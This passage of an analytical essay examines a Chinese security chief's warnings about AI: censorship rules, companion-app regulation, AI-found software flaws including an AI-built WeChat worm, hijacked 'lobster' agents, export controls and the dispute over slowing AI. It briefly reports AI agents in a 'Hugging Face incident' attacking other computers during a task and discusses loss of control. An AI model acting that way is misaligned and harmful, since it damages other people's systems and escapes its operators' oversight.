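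China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, more than a year before the first protests in Tunisia, so the Arab Spring can't have started its internet censorship. The uprisings more likely confirmed a fear the leadership already had and gave it a reason to extend that censorship.

The second half is more convincing, since the Party now relies on internet companies for much of the control. In early September the internet regulator reported on a campaign against abuses of AI in 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). It said that platforms including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the microblogging site Weibo had improved the models that detect forbidden content and enlarged their libraries of faces, voices and earlier violations. Software that recognises a celebrity's face in a fraudulent advertisement can also recognise a leader's face in a satirical video. The regulator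 also said that the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao and Ernie Bot had vetted their training text and restricted what the chatbots produce.

China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, encourages this use of AI. The second paragraph of its new article on AI introduces the idea of using AI to govern the risks of AI, according to 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), a commentary from a state-run youth news site. Officials also use the platforms to spread their own message. Martin's report links to a WeChat copy of Chen's essay, which warns about manipulation on social media.

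If AI follows the pattern of social media, the Party can fear AI propaganda without wanting less AI. It feared social media too, and China ended up with both heavy censorship and an enormous social media industry. But officials could see a social media post and order the platform to delete it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private, so controlling it means controlling what the model is likely to write before anyone asks.

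### Registering the models

China extended its internet rules to one kind of AI service after another. A regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, one on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) in January 2023, and one on generative AI in August 2023.

Registration depends on a political test. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, explains that providers of deep synthesis, and the companies that supply the underlying technology, must file their algorithms with the internet regulator if the service has "public-opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". The generative AI regulation uses the same test and adds a security assessment. The test does not depend on how capable a model is or whether it might escape control. A weak chatbot with millions of users can influence public opinion. Amodei would worry more about a very powerful model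 that a company uses only in its own laboratory, but such a model cannot influence public opinion, and the generative AI regulation does not cover it.

Newer rules on ethical review come closer to combining the two concerns. Han Kun (2026) lists three kinds of AI work that have needed review by outside experts since March 2026: algorithms able to guide "social consciousness", systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect emotions or health, and highly autonomous decision systems for safety-critical settings. Developers whose registration under the older rules included an ethics review don't have to repeat the expert review.

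Registration also gives the regulator power over foreign companies that want Chinese users. By mid-July 2026, seven AI models that run on phones, including Apple's, had passed registration, according to a headline in Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper.

### Limits on what a model may produce

The generative AI regulation requires output to respect "socialist core values", the Party's official list of virtues, and bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. The 2026 rules on AI companions repeat these bans in more detail. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the forbidden material includes separatism, rumours, illegal religious activity and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that discredit its own record. Training data must also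 conform to socialist core values.

Companies therefore have to intervene at several stages. They can remove forbidden text before training, add examples that teach the model what to avoid, and filter its answers before users see them. This work has something in common with alignment, since both require reliable control over a model's behaviour, so political censorship may have given Chinese companies practice in steering models. It would not have taught them much about the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which did harm through their actions on other people's computers, because a filter that blocks forbidden opinions will let an ordinary-looking command through.

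Legislators raised the penalties under the Cybersecurity Law when they revised it. A network operator that neglects its security duties and causes especially serious harm now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), and the people directly responsible can each be fined up to 1 million yuan. These fines are small for a large technology company, so the regulator's power to keep a service off the market probably does more to make companies obey.

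### Labels on synthetic media

Since September 2025, companies have also had to give AI-generated content both explicit and implicit labels. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a notice on a video. An implicit label is hidden in the file's data so that platforms and investigators can trace where the content came from. Platforms that distribute the content also have duties under the rules.

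Labels help when an ordinary user shares a video made with a law-abiding company's product. They are much less effective against the hostile forces Chen describes, who can generate material abroad with tools that add no label. Zou says that tools for removing hidden labels are improving along with the labels. A labelling rule might even help a skilled forger if people come to assume that unlabelled videos are real.

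Other governments have adopted similar rules. Zou points out that the European Union's duty to mark synthetic content took effect in August 2026, and that more than 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in elections or political communication. Chen's worry about fabricated videos is ordinary. China's rules stand out because, besides requiring labels on fabricated videos, they ban even true statements that count as subversive.

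### The rules on AI companions

China's first rules specifically for human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public a continuing emotional relationship. Customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also offer such a relationship.

Incitement to subversion comes first among the banned activities in Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), a report on the rules that Xinhua's website carried, and encouragement of suicide comes second. But most of the text has little to do with politics:

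- Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.
- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind those who show signs of dependence, and let people leave a conversation without trying to keep them.
- If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
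- They may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, with exceptions where the law provides for them.

Before a service opens, the provider must assess its safety and send a report to the internet regulator in its province. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings before listing it, and must remove apps that break the rules. The fines are small, usually 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and at most 200,000 where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. As with registration, a company has more to fear from being removed from app stores.

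张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, also describe the rules mainly as protection against dependence, confusion between AI and reality, and psychological harm. Political fear therefore does not explain the whole regulation. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, a legal analysis on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites suicides among American teenagers who had talked intensively with chatbots as part of the background. Zhang doubts that the rules can work as written, because they sort services by type, while a user can become just as attached to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. It is also unclear how a company would measure whether its product flatters users too much.

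AI companions could still serve Chen's propagandists. A person who trusts a virtual friend may accept political opinions from it that they would ignore in an anonymous comment, and nobody else sees the conversation. The regulator therefore has a political reason to care about emotional dependence, though the rules do not state it.

### How much AI propaganda reaches people

Chen gives no figures for how many people AI propaganda reaches or persuades. During the regulator's campaign in the summer of 2026, officials and platforms removed more than 5.61 million items, took action against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps.

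These figures measure removals, not how many people saw an item before it disappeared or how many similar items the censors missed. They also cover everything from pornography to fake news, so nobody can tell from them how many items were political rumours.

In the published cases, some accounts had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots. Others faked scenes of disasters and rescues, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dancers, or made disturbing cartoons for children. One group advertised software that runs accounts and writes comments while posing as real people, which is the water army that Chen describes. But the regulator complains that this software produced masses of low-quality, near-identical text, and mentions no political purpose for it. It doesn't describe any of the cases as foreign propaganda.

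This is only weak evidence against Chen. A regulator might avoid describing a successful political rumour for fear of spreading it, and the Ministry of State Security may handle foreign campaigns separately and in secret. The regulator's campaign was also aimed at commercial and social abuses from the start. Still, if hostile forces were flooding Chinese platforms with AI-made propaganda, a public warning about the misuse of AI would probably include at least one example, and the regulator's examples were mostly of people seeking clicks and money.

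The fear may still be reasonable, because the tools exist and are cheap, and a government can prepare for an attack that hasn't happened yet. Chen's warning is much like Amodei's about a global botnet, except that Amodei extrapolates from a specific incident. Chen says the abuse is already happening, which is a stronger claim and needs more evidence than he gives.

### What "stability" includes

China also makes this argument abroad. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation, or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems, according to the Chinese text on the security news site 安全内参. Many governments could agree to such a rule, which would forbid Chinese influence campaigns as well as American ones. But in China "social system" includes one-party rule, so a foreign chatbot that explains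 the case for free elections could count as interference.

Critics of China's government object that "stability" combines protecting the public with suppressing dissent, and Chen's wording supports their objection. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the danger to "adversaries". The Chinese text also blames "individuals with ulterior motives", a phrase officials often apply to domestic critics. Chen's description therefore fits both a foreign intelligence agency with ten thousand fake accounts and a Chinese citizen who uses AI to illustrate a complaint about a local official.

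Some of the official concern about AI-made content is genuine. Fake footage of an earthquake can send people running in the wrong direction, and voice cloning helps swindlers rob the elderly. Most of the cases in the regulator's summer campaign would also trouble officials in a democracy, although few democracies would punish someone for a comic version of *Journey to the West*. The ban on historical nihilism, however, protects the Party's reputation, and a historian can violate it by writing an accurate account.

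The published statistics probably make the protective part look larger than it is. When a platform removes a fake disaster video, the regulator can count the removal. If developers have trained a model not to discuss the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, it gives an evasive answer or changes the subject. That leaves no post to delete or account to punish, so the evasion isn't counted among the 5.61 million removed items.

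## Cyberattacks and leaked secrets

Chen doesn't name those who spread propaganda, but in discussing cyberattacks he names two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He also gives them Chinese names, which Stan (2026) translates as "myth" and "cyber" in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*.

Chen says the two models mark a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber conflict. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read data or take over a machine. Specialists used to need weeks or months to find such a flaw and turn it into a working attack. Chen writes that some countries and organisations can now discover flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route through a network and carry out complex hacking tasks. Attacks then take less skill and money. He calls this a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure,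 the legal term for the computer systems behind services such as electricity, banking and transport.

He conflates two fears. One is that a foreign state with an exceptional model could prepare attacks that China can't match, and the other is that a cheap model could let almost anyone attack. Restricting the best models to a few American organizations reduces the number of possible attackers, but from Beijing's point of view it leaves the most dangerous ones better equipped.

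### What the models can do

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos to selected users only. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model can find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that Anthropic let more than 40 organisations use a preview to strengthen their defences under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI also has a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

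Chen gives no example of an attack that used either model and doesn't accuse anyone of using them against China. When Martin wrote about the essay in mid-September, reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion. The maker can repair a flaw once someone reports it, so a record number of reports isn't bad news in itself.

The best example of attacks needing less skill comes from China. Days before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude for what the company called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group found several zero-day flaws (ones the maker doesn't yet know about) in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

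Chen doesn't mention such cases or China's own offensive operations. Beijing routinely denies conducting any, but Western governments and companies have attributed many attacks to it. Martin also cites leaked technical documents that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. Chen's omissions don't make the warning false, but a security minister has an obvious reason to present China as a victim of cyberattacks.

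### Who may use the defensive tools

American labs and governments fear the same attacks. Amodei lists AI cyberattacks among the most serious forms of misuse, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. The two sides disagree about who should have these models and who may use them for defence.

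Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, put the Chinese complaint most bluntly at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. Shen reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that had made finding vulnerabilities a hundred times faster. He thought the United States had been astute to create Project Glasswing, but objected that China was not part of it. American organisations could scan Chinese systems for flaws, he said, while Chinese defenders couldn't even see the model. He wanted a Chinese equivalent because such a weapon "cannot be held solely in the hands of others" and because it would deter attacks, as nuclear states deter one another.

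Zhou's company sells security products, so he gains if China spends more on them. His nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a missile still works after the enemy learns it exists, while a software flaw loses most of its value once the maker fixes it. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would probably be most useful for finding flaws in Chinese software before foreigners do, which doesn't require threatening anyone.

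Chen's complaint about access is harder to dismiss. When a Glasswing member fixes a program used worldwide, Chinese users can install the fix too, but software written and used mainly in China gets no such help. One of Chen's remedies is to keep core technologies under China's own control, according to METROHK's *陳一新警告人工智能威脅國家安全* (2026). That would make China depend more on domestic software and increase its need for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

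Sharing the model looks reckless from the American side because anything a Chinese partner in Glasswing learned could reach state hackers before anyone had repaired the software. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days.

Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, reported on 30 June that China had released a model as good as Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, and that the US government was concerned. If the comparison is right, China went without such a tool for less than three months. Chen's warning names no Chinese model, although a foreign government could reasonably consider one a threat. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Chinese security firms and elite state universities were also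 responding to Mythos by building AI agents and training specialists, for attack as well as defence.

Restrictions on American models can also get in the way of defenders outside China. *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* (Colliander, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that after an intrusion in July, Hugging Face found the more restricted American models less useful for its investigation and used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Chinese developers argue that such restrictions are why security teams need open-weight models, which they can inspect and adapt. But attackers can adapt the same models, and nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters are public. China's preference for open models would weaken an American monopoly on these capabilities and make attacks easier for the amateurs Chen also worries about.

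Some people in the field regard the danger as mutual. Jia Zijian, founder of the Singapore-based company Inspired AI, fears models that can crack critical passwords or national security codes. He told AFP that whichever country lacked defences would be vulnerable to the other. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), which carries AFP's report, also quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University. Sun thinks both powers increasingly share an understanding of the risks, but that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technological development.

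### The WeChat demonstration

Zhou had warned that Americans could scan Chinese software for flaws. Within weeks Calif, a small security firm in Palo Alto, California, did so with WeChat, China's most important app, and then told the app's owner. On 8 September Calif announced that it had used AI to build a WeChat worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next.

Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm that the company demonstrated on three phones. A call from a contact was enough to take over a WeChat account within seconds, even if the owner never answered, and the worm then used that account to reach the next phone. Calif estimated that an attacker could have compromised more than a billion phones or accounts. The attacker could also send messages in the owner's name, and a rumour is more believable when it seems to come from a friend, so Thorbecke thinks the episode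 shows how the social disorder and cyberattacks that Chen fears could occur together.

Calif writes that its team and its AI tools found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, and that the worm took another week. A larger team would once have needed months. AI did most of the work, while people chose the target and worked out how to test it safely. The elapsed time was longer, since Calif's engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July and finished the demonstration on 11 August. The flaw may also have been unusual, as Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, called it "exceptional", according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*.

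Calif used a mix of open-source and leading American models but declined to name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether open-source models alone would have been enough. This matters for the argument about Mythos, because keeping it from China or from criminals achieves little if models that anyone can download can do the same work.

Tencent received the report on 24 July. The next day, Calif found that its WeChat accounts had been banned, and it didn't get them back until 29 July. New versions of the app that blocked the attack came out on 21 August, and a week later Calif confirmed that protections on Tencent's servers covered every user. Calif's Bruce Dang told Thorbecke that the disclosure had gone smoothly and that Tencent's engineers were responsive. That is a generous description given the ban, but Tencent did protect its users before the public learned of the danger.

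Calif concludes that blaming AI and trying to curtail its development would be "the wrong lesson". It argues that the flaws already exist and that AI now lets people find and repair them quickly. It believes there are more "good guys" than bad ones, and that AI gives the good ones the advantage if they pay attention. Thorbecke attributes this passage to Duong, although the post carries the byline of Calif's research team. In a social media post quoted by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Duong wrote that the United States and China shouldn't disagree about keeping billions of people safe online.

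Calif's own dates only partly support this optimism. Its team had a working attack six days after reporting the flaw, but the updated app took four weeks and protecting every user took up to five. A criminal who had found the flaw on the same day would have had about three weeks to use it before the update. AI sped up the discovery far more than the repair, which still depended on a large company checking a report and changing its product. Calif also sells such security research, so a slowdown in AI would hurt its business.

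Its argument doesn't rebut Amodei's case for slowing down either, because Amodei mainly wants time to deal with AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Calif itself fears that one lab accident could release a half-finished worm, and compares this to WannaCry, the malware that hit hospitals in 2017. Even people who reject a slowdown can think that developers of dangerous tools need time to handle them carefully.

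### Foreign spies and careless users

In the text printed by 金融界, Chen accuses foreign intelligence services of using AI to crawl websites, mine data and build profiles of people. He writes that they are after important state data, companies' trade secrets and citizens' private information.

Spies have always collected open information. A tender for special steel, a job advertisement and an engineer's conference talk may each be harmless, but together they could show an analyst where China is building a new submarine. Intelligence agencies never had enough analysts who could read Chinese to do this for every factory. They could use language models to sort through far more material and have people examine the promising cases.

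The other leaks don't involve spies. Chen says some Chinese users lack security awareness and put sensitive information into foreign AI products, which has sent data abroad on a large scale. For example, an official who asks a foreign chatbot to shorten a confidential report sends the whole report to a company's computers in another country. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in mainland China, so many users reach them through resellers, and a dishonest reseller can also keep a copy.

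Chen gives no figure for the leaks and describes no case, but the Hunan students illustrate his point. An American company worked out where two of its Chinese users studied and what they were trying to do. The company used that information to expose misuse, but an intelligence service would find the same kind of information useful.

Other governments have similar worries about Chinese products. Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. The danger depends on which country runs the computers, so better alignment would not reduce it. The obvious remedy is to keep sensitive data at home and use domestic products, which in China also gives local AI companies more customers.

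American labs are more worried about Chinese competitors distilling their models, which means training other models on their outputs. Both countries complain that the other extracts something valuable through AI services, though Chen's concern is with what users type in.

### The "lobster" agents

Chen's last example involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. It is nicknamed "Lobster" in Chinese and became hugely popular in China in early 2026. Unlike a chatbot, which can reveal only what someone types into it, an agent like OpenClaw may have permission to open files, send messages and run other programs, so anyone who takes it over gets those permissions too. Chen calls remote takeover and leaks of users' information "structural" problems of such tools.

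About six months earlier, in March, China's National Cybersecurity Alert Center warned that nearly 23,000 OpenClaw users' systems were exposed on the internet and likely targets for attack, according to Particle.news' *WeChat Adds ClawBot Plug-In, Extending OpenClaw’s Reach in China*. China's national vulnerability database advised users to limit the agents' permissions and tighten their settings. Some companies, universities and state-owned enterprises restricted or banned the software. Meanwhile, Tencent introduced a plug-in that lets people control their OpenClaw agents from inside WeChat.

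The number of exposed systems was tiny by Chinese standards, and exposure doesn't mean anyone broke in. But a single careless employee with an agent on an office computer could open a whole network to an intruder. Banning agents at work is a sensible response, though it can't do much about an employee who takes documents home.

Hijacked agents also blur the distinction between misuse and loss of control. In *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦* (2026), a commentary published on 16 September, Li Zhengwei, a journalist at the state newspaper Guangming Daily, warned that attackers could use agents with extensive permissions as a "springboard" or "Trojan horse", and counted this among the risks of "extreme loss of control". As in Chen's example, control passes to another person, who exploits the agents for malicious ends, so this is still misuse. A Chinese author who writes about "loss of control" therefore does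 not necessarily fear what Hubinger and Coxon fear.

Rules for agents can address both dangers. Colliander, again citing Reuters, reports that Chinese guidelines from May 2026 require developers to be able to detect, interrupt, block and reverse an agent's mistakes, and leave the final decision to the user. An emergency stop works whether an agent has a bad goal or is controlled by an intruder, as long as the intruder hasn't disabled the stop.

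### Using AI against AI

China's main legal answer to cyberattacks is the revised Cybersecurity Law. Xinhua said in July that the revision brought AI into China's legal system for cybersecurity. The new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, along with ethical rules, risk monitoring and oversight. It also supports using AI and other new technologies to protect networks better. Like Chen, the article treats AI as an industry to build and a tool for defence as well as a source of danger.

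The article states policy and does not oblige a power station or hospital to buy an AI defence system. Operators instead face pressure from the law's security duties and the higher fines for neglecting them. These may lead a bank to repair known flaws, but they can't make it find one that has been discovered only with a foreign model.

That is the reason for what Chinese commentators call "AI against AI". Li argues that defenders should use AI to watch networks continuously and give early warning, instead of waiting for an attack and cleaning up afterwards. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company QiAnXin, had made a similar case to 中国电子报 (2026) in March. He wanted AI defences to stay ahead of the risks, with security measures at every stage of an AI product's life and stricter control of permissions. Qi's company sells such defences, but the argument is sound as far as speed goes,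 because people can't inspect every line of code or every connection fast enough to keep up with an automated attacker.

An AI defender needs extensive access to do this. To stop an intruder, it may have to read traffic, disconnect machines and change software before a person has approved each step. Similar permissions make a hijacked "lobster" dangerous, and the defender would have them inside the critical infrastructure Chen wants to protect. A hostile government could try to take over the defender, and a defender that misunderstood its task could disconnect a hospital even without an attack.

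## Foreign monopoly and military disadvantage

To fight AI with AI, a defender needs good models and enough chips to run them. Chen's fourth risk is that a few countries will keep both for themselves. In the text that 金融界 printed, he starts from the advantages that "relevant countries" have built up in basic theory, model architectures and computing power. He accuses them of using four instruments to protect that lead in the name of national security. Chen only names the instruments, but they work roughly like this:

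- Entity lists name foreign companies that domestic firms may not supply with certain goods without a government licence.
- Technology controls stop a whole class of goods, such as advanced AI chips, from going to a country, whoever the buyer is.
- Industry standards favour the companies that write them, since competitors have to redesign their products to comply.
- Closed models stay on computers that the developer controls. Customers pay for access, and the developer or its government can end it at any time.

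Chen is clearly referring to the United States, though he doesn't name it here. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces the grievance to the first Trump administration, which put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List. The Biden administration followed with "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, and the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese large models outright.

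A lead in computing power can also grow by itself. The country with more chips can train better models and run more experiments, and the experiments lead to methods that get more out of each chip. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" and expected the gap between the United States and China to widen as export controls took effect. Chen describes much the same mechanism, but CNAS wants Washington to preserve it.

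The controls are only part of the reason China is behind. American companies are also richer, which Chen's list of instruments leaves out. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more, and he blamed a shortage of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

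An event in June illustrates Chen's point about closed models better than any example he gives. The US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a China Daily commentary, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain that Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere. Sherwood News also reported the worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic doesn't serve mainland China, so customers in countries friendly to the United States lost more than Chinese customers did. For a government in India or Brazil, that is probably a stronger argument against depending on American AI than anything in Chen's essay.

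As with propaganda, the harm here comes from governments and companies whose AI models work as intended.

### Sensing, deciding and striking faster

Chen's sixth risk is that the country with weaker AI loses a war. He writes that warfare is entering an "intelligent" age, in which the side whose algorithms give it finer perception, more accurate judgement and more precise strikes will hold the initiative.

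The initiative depends on speed. An army has to find a target, identify it, decide whether to attack and hit it. If this takes two hours and a missile launcher moves every hour, the launcher will be gone before the strike lands. AI that sorts drone video and intercepted messages could cut the process to minutes, and the launcher's crew would then have to spend its time hiding. The slower side keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed, even if its weapons are just as powerful.

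Chen cites the recent US and Israeli conflict with Iran. He says armies there used AI to combine intelligence, assist decisions, recognise targets, support combat and shape what people believed, and that AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one. He doesn't mention Anthropic in this passage, but Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* cites Western media reports that the US military used Claude in operations against Iran and Venezuela. A Chinese officer who reads Amodei's warnings about AI-controlled Chinese drones may well know of these reports.

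The war is weaker evidence for Chen's claim than he suggests. The United States and Israel had much stronger air forces than Iran and would have had the initiative even without language models, so the outcome can't show how much AI contributed. The war does show that American forces use AI in combat, which is enough to alarm a rival's security minister.

The two risks are connected because many chips that can train a chatbot can also train a system that recognises military targets. Beijing therefore sees export controls on chips for civilian data centres as a limit on its defences. American officials largely agree that the controls limit China's military, and they impose them for that reason.

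Chen doesn't consider how the pursuit of speed affects human control. If the side that decides first wins, each army has a reason to remove the officer who checks the machine's advice. The American side said Trump and Xi had agreed in November to keep humans involved. Such a promise would address that danger but leave the weaker side just as far behind.

### Why a slowdown can look like a trap

If the leading country alone slowed down, the country behind would benefit. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind American ones and both countries progress at the same speed. If American companies halve their speed and Chinese companies maintain theirs, China will catch up in eighteen months.

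If both countries halved their pace of AI development, China would gain nothing. The capability gap between their models would stay the same, but Chinese companies would need eighteen months instead of nine to reach the current American level, even without export controls. If chip restrictions slowed China further, the capability gap would grow too.

Amodei wants America's lead over China to grow. In the passage that Global Times quotes, he predicts that his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considers most important geopolitically. He also hopes to negotiate a common pace with China. From Beijing's perspective, the United States would be asking for an agreement to slow down just when its own restrictions had put China in the weakest position. If AI decides wars and a lead in AI reinforces itself, accepting such an agreement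 could make China's inferiority permanent.

The Chinese state press does not object to slowing down as such. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, an article in China Daily argued for going more slowly and making AI safe first. It said countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. On that view, the leading country should slow down first, whereas Amodei would have it slow down only as far as its lead allows.

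### The charge that safety serves containment

Chinese state newspapers had accused Anthropic of using policy to hurt its competitors months before it called for a slowdown. They were responding to its May paper on 2028, which asked Washington to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese labs from distilling American models and promote American AI abroad. On 20 May, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), which argued that Anthropic's paper was essentially about protecting the company's commercial interests.

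Science and Technology Daily made a fuller case on 10 June in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. The article attributes three aims to the company: to make itself look superior by portraying Chinese models as copies, to have the government hamper its competitors, and to win foreign customers with Washington's help. It adds that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. At those prices, Anthropic has good reason to worry about cheaper Chinese models. Both articles predate Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, so neither addresses it.

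The dispute over distillation added another grievance on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's answer to the American accusations. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but American companies object to competitors using it on their models without permission. It is also one of the cheaper ways for a lab with few chips to catch up, so in China a ban on it looks like another part of the blockade.

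Stan reported on 14 September that the ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". The report is probably mistaken, because the ministry had said nearly the same thing about the distillation accusations three days before the essay came out.

Global Times linked these complaints to the proposed slowdown on Sunday 13 September. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script", 2026) presents Amodei's plan as first getting China by the throat to widen the gap, then offering conditional talks about slowing down together. The newspaper lists three measures against China: the ban on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and protection against the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters). It concludes that the real purpose is to preserve American hegemony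 and shut China out of AI governance.

That reading of the sequence is fair, but the listed measures are weaker evidence than Global Times suggests. A developer worried only about terrorists would also protect its model weights from theft. The chip ban is much better evidence because it applies to China specifically and would slow even the most careful Chinese lab.

In the same editorial, Global Times accepts that rapid progress in AI has brought a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem for all humanity. It then uses the danger to argue against Amodei, claiming that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development" (English wording from The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Global Times doesn't explain how. It could be right if Chinese labs cut off from foreign safety research repeated mistakes others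 had already made, but a lab with fewer chips would also take longer to build anything dangerous.

Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times, went further the same evening in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* ("The US side is trying hard to suffocate China, but has suddenly run out of breath itself"). He writes that AI shows signs of betraying humanity and that Amodei has no idea what to do about it, but he treats this as an American problem. He compares American AI to a huge brain with a feeble body that sits at home with nothing to do and gets into trouble, and says Chinese AI works in factories, banks and hospitals. Useful work does not keep a model's goals in line with its developer's, however, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had a task when they began attacking other computers.

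### Does Amodei mean it?

In the Monday report, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Amodei could answer that he fears both that AI will escape everyone's control and that an authoritarian government will get the most powerful AI and keep it under control. Someone with both fears would want to slow down without losing the lead. Anthropic also argued in May that a secure lead would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. A lab that is a year ahead can spend an extra month on testing and keep its lead, while a lab that is only a week ahead would fall behind. On this argument, holding China back is a means to safety, whereas Global Times alleges the reverse.

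The commercial explanation is still plausible. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that a company whose technology supposedly decides the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, with more political influence and a higher valuation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that this approach has worked for other companies. Palantir and Scale AI warned Washington about China while seeking defence work, and both won large military contracts. In his September essay, Amodei promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

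Since both explanations predict that Anthropic will talk about danger, only its conduct can separate them, especially where its beliefs and its profits conflict:

| What Anthropic did | Points to sincere fear | Leaves room for a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei called for strong export controls in January 2025 | He held this view two weeks before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese competition famous | The controls cost Anthropic little and hurt possible competitors |
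| In September 2025 it refused customers that Chinese companies own, wherever they operate | It gave up sales that its rivals could take | The ban also makes distillation harder |
| In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | The government ordered all agencies to stop using Claude | The dispute had nothing to do with China |
| In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Delay is expensive in a fast race | The delay is short, and Anthropic chose its length |

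Amodei (2025) and a co-author published the January 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal. Chhabra (2025) described the ban on Chinese-owned customers in testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, which was then the only frontier company with such a rule. Parekh (2026) describes the November measures in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, including a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage.

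The quarrel with the Pentagon is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for its principles. On China the evidence is mixed, and the company has not yet faced the hardest tests. One is whether it would still want everyone to slow down if OpenAI overtook it. Another is whether it would support selling China more chips if China accepted inspections of its laboratories. Supporting the sales would be hard to explain as commercial self-interest, but refusing would be weak evidence of its motives, since either fear of the Communist Party or fear of cheap competitors could lead it to refuse.

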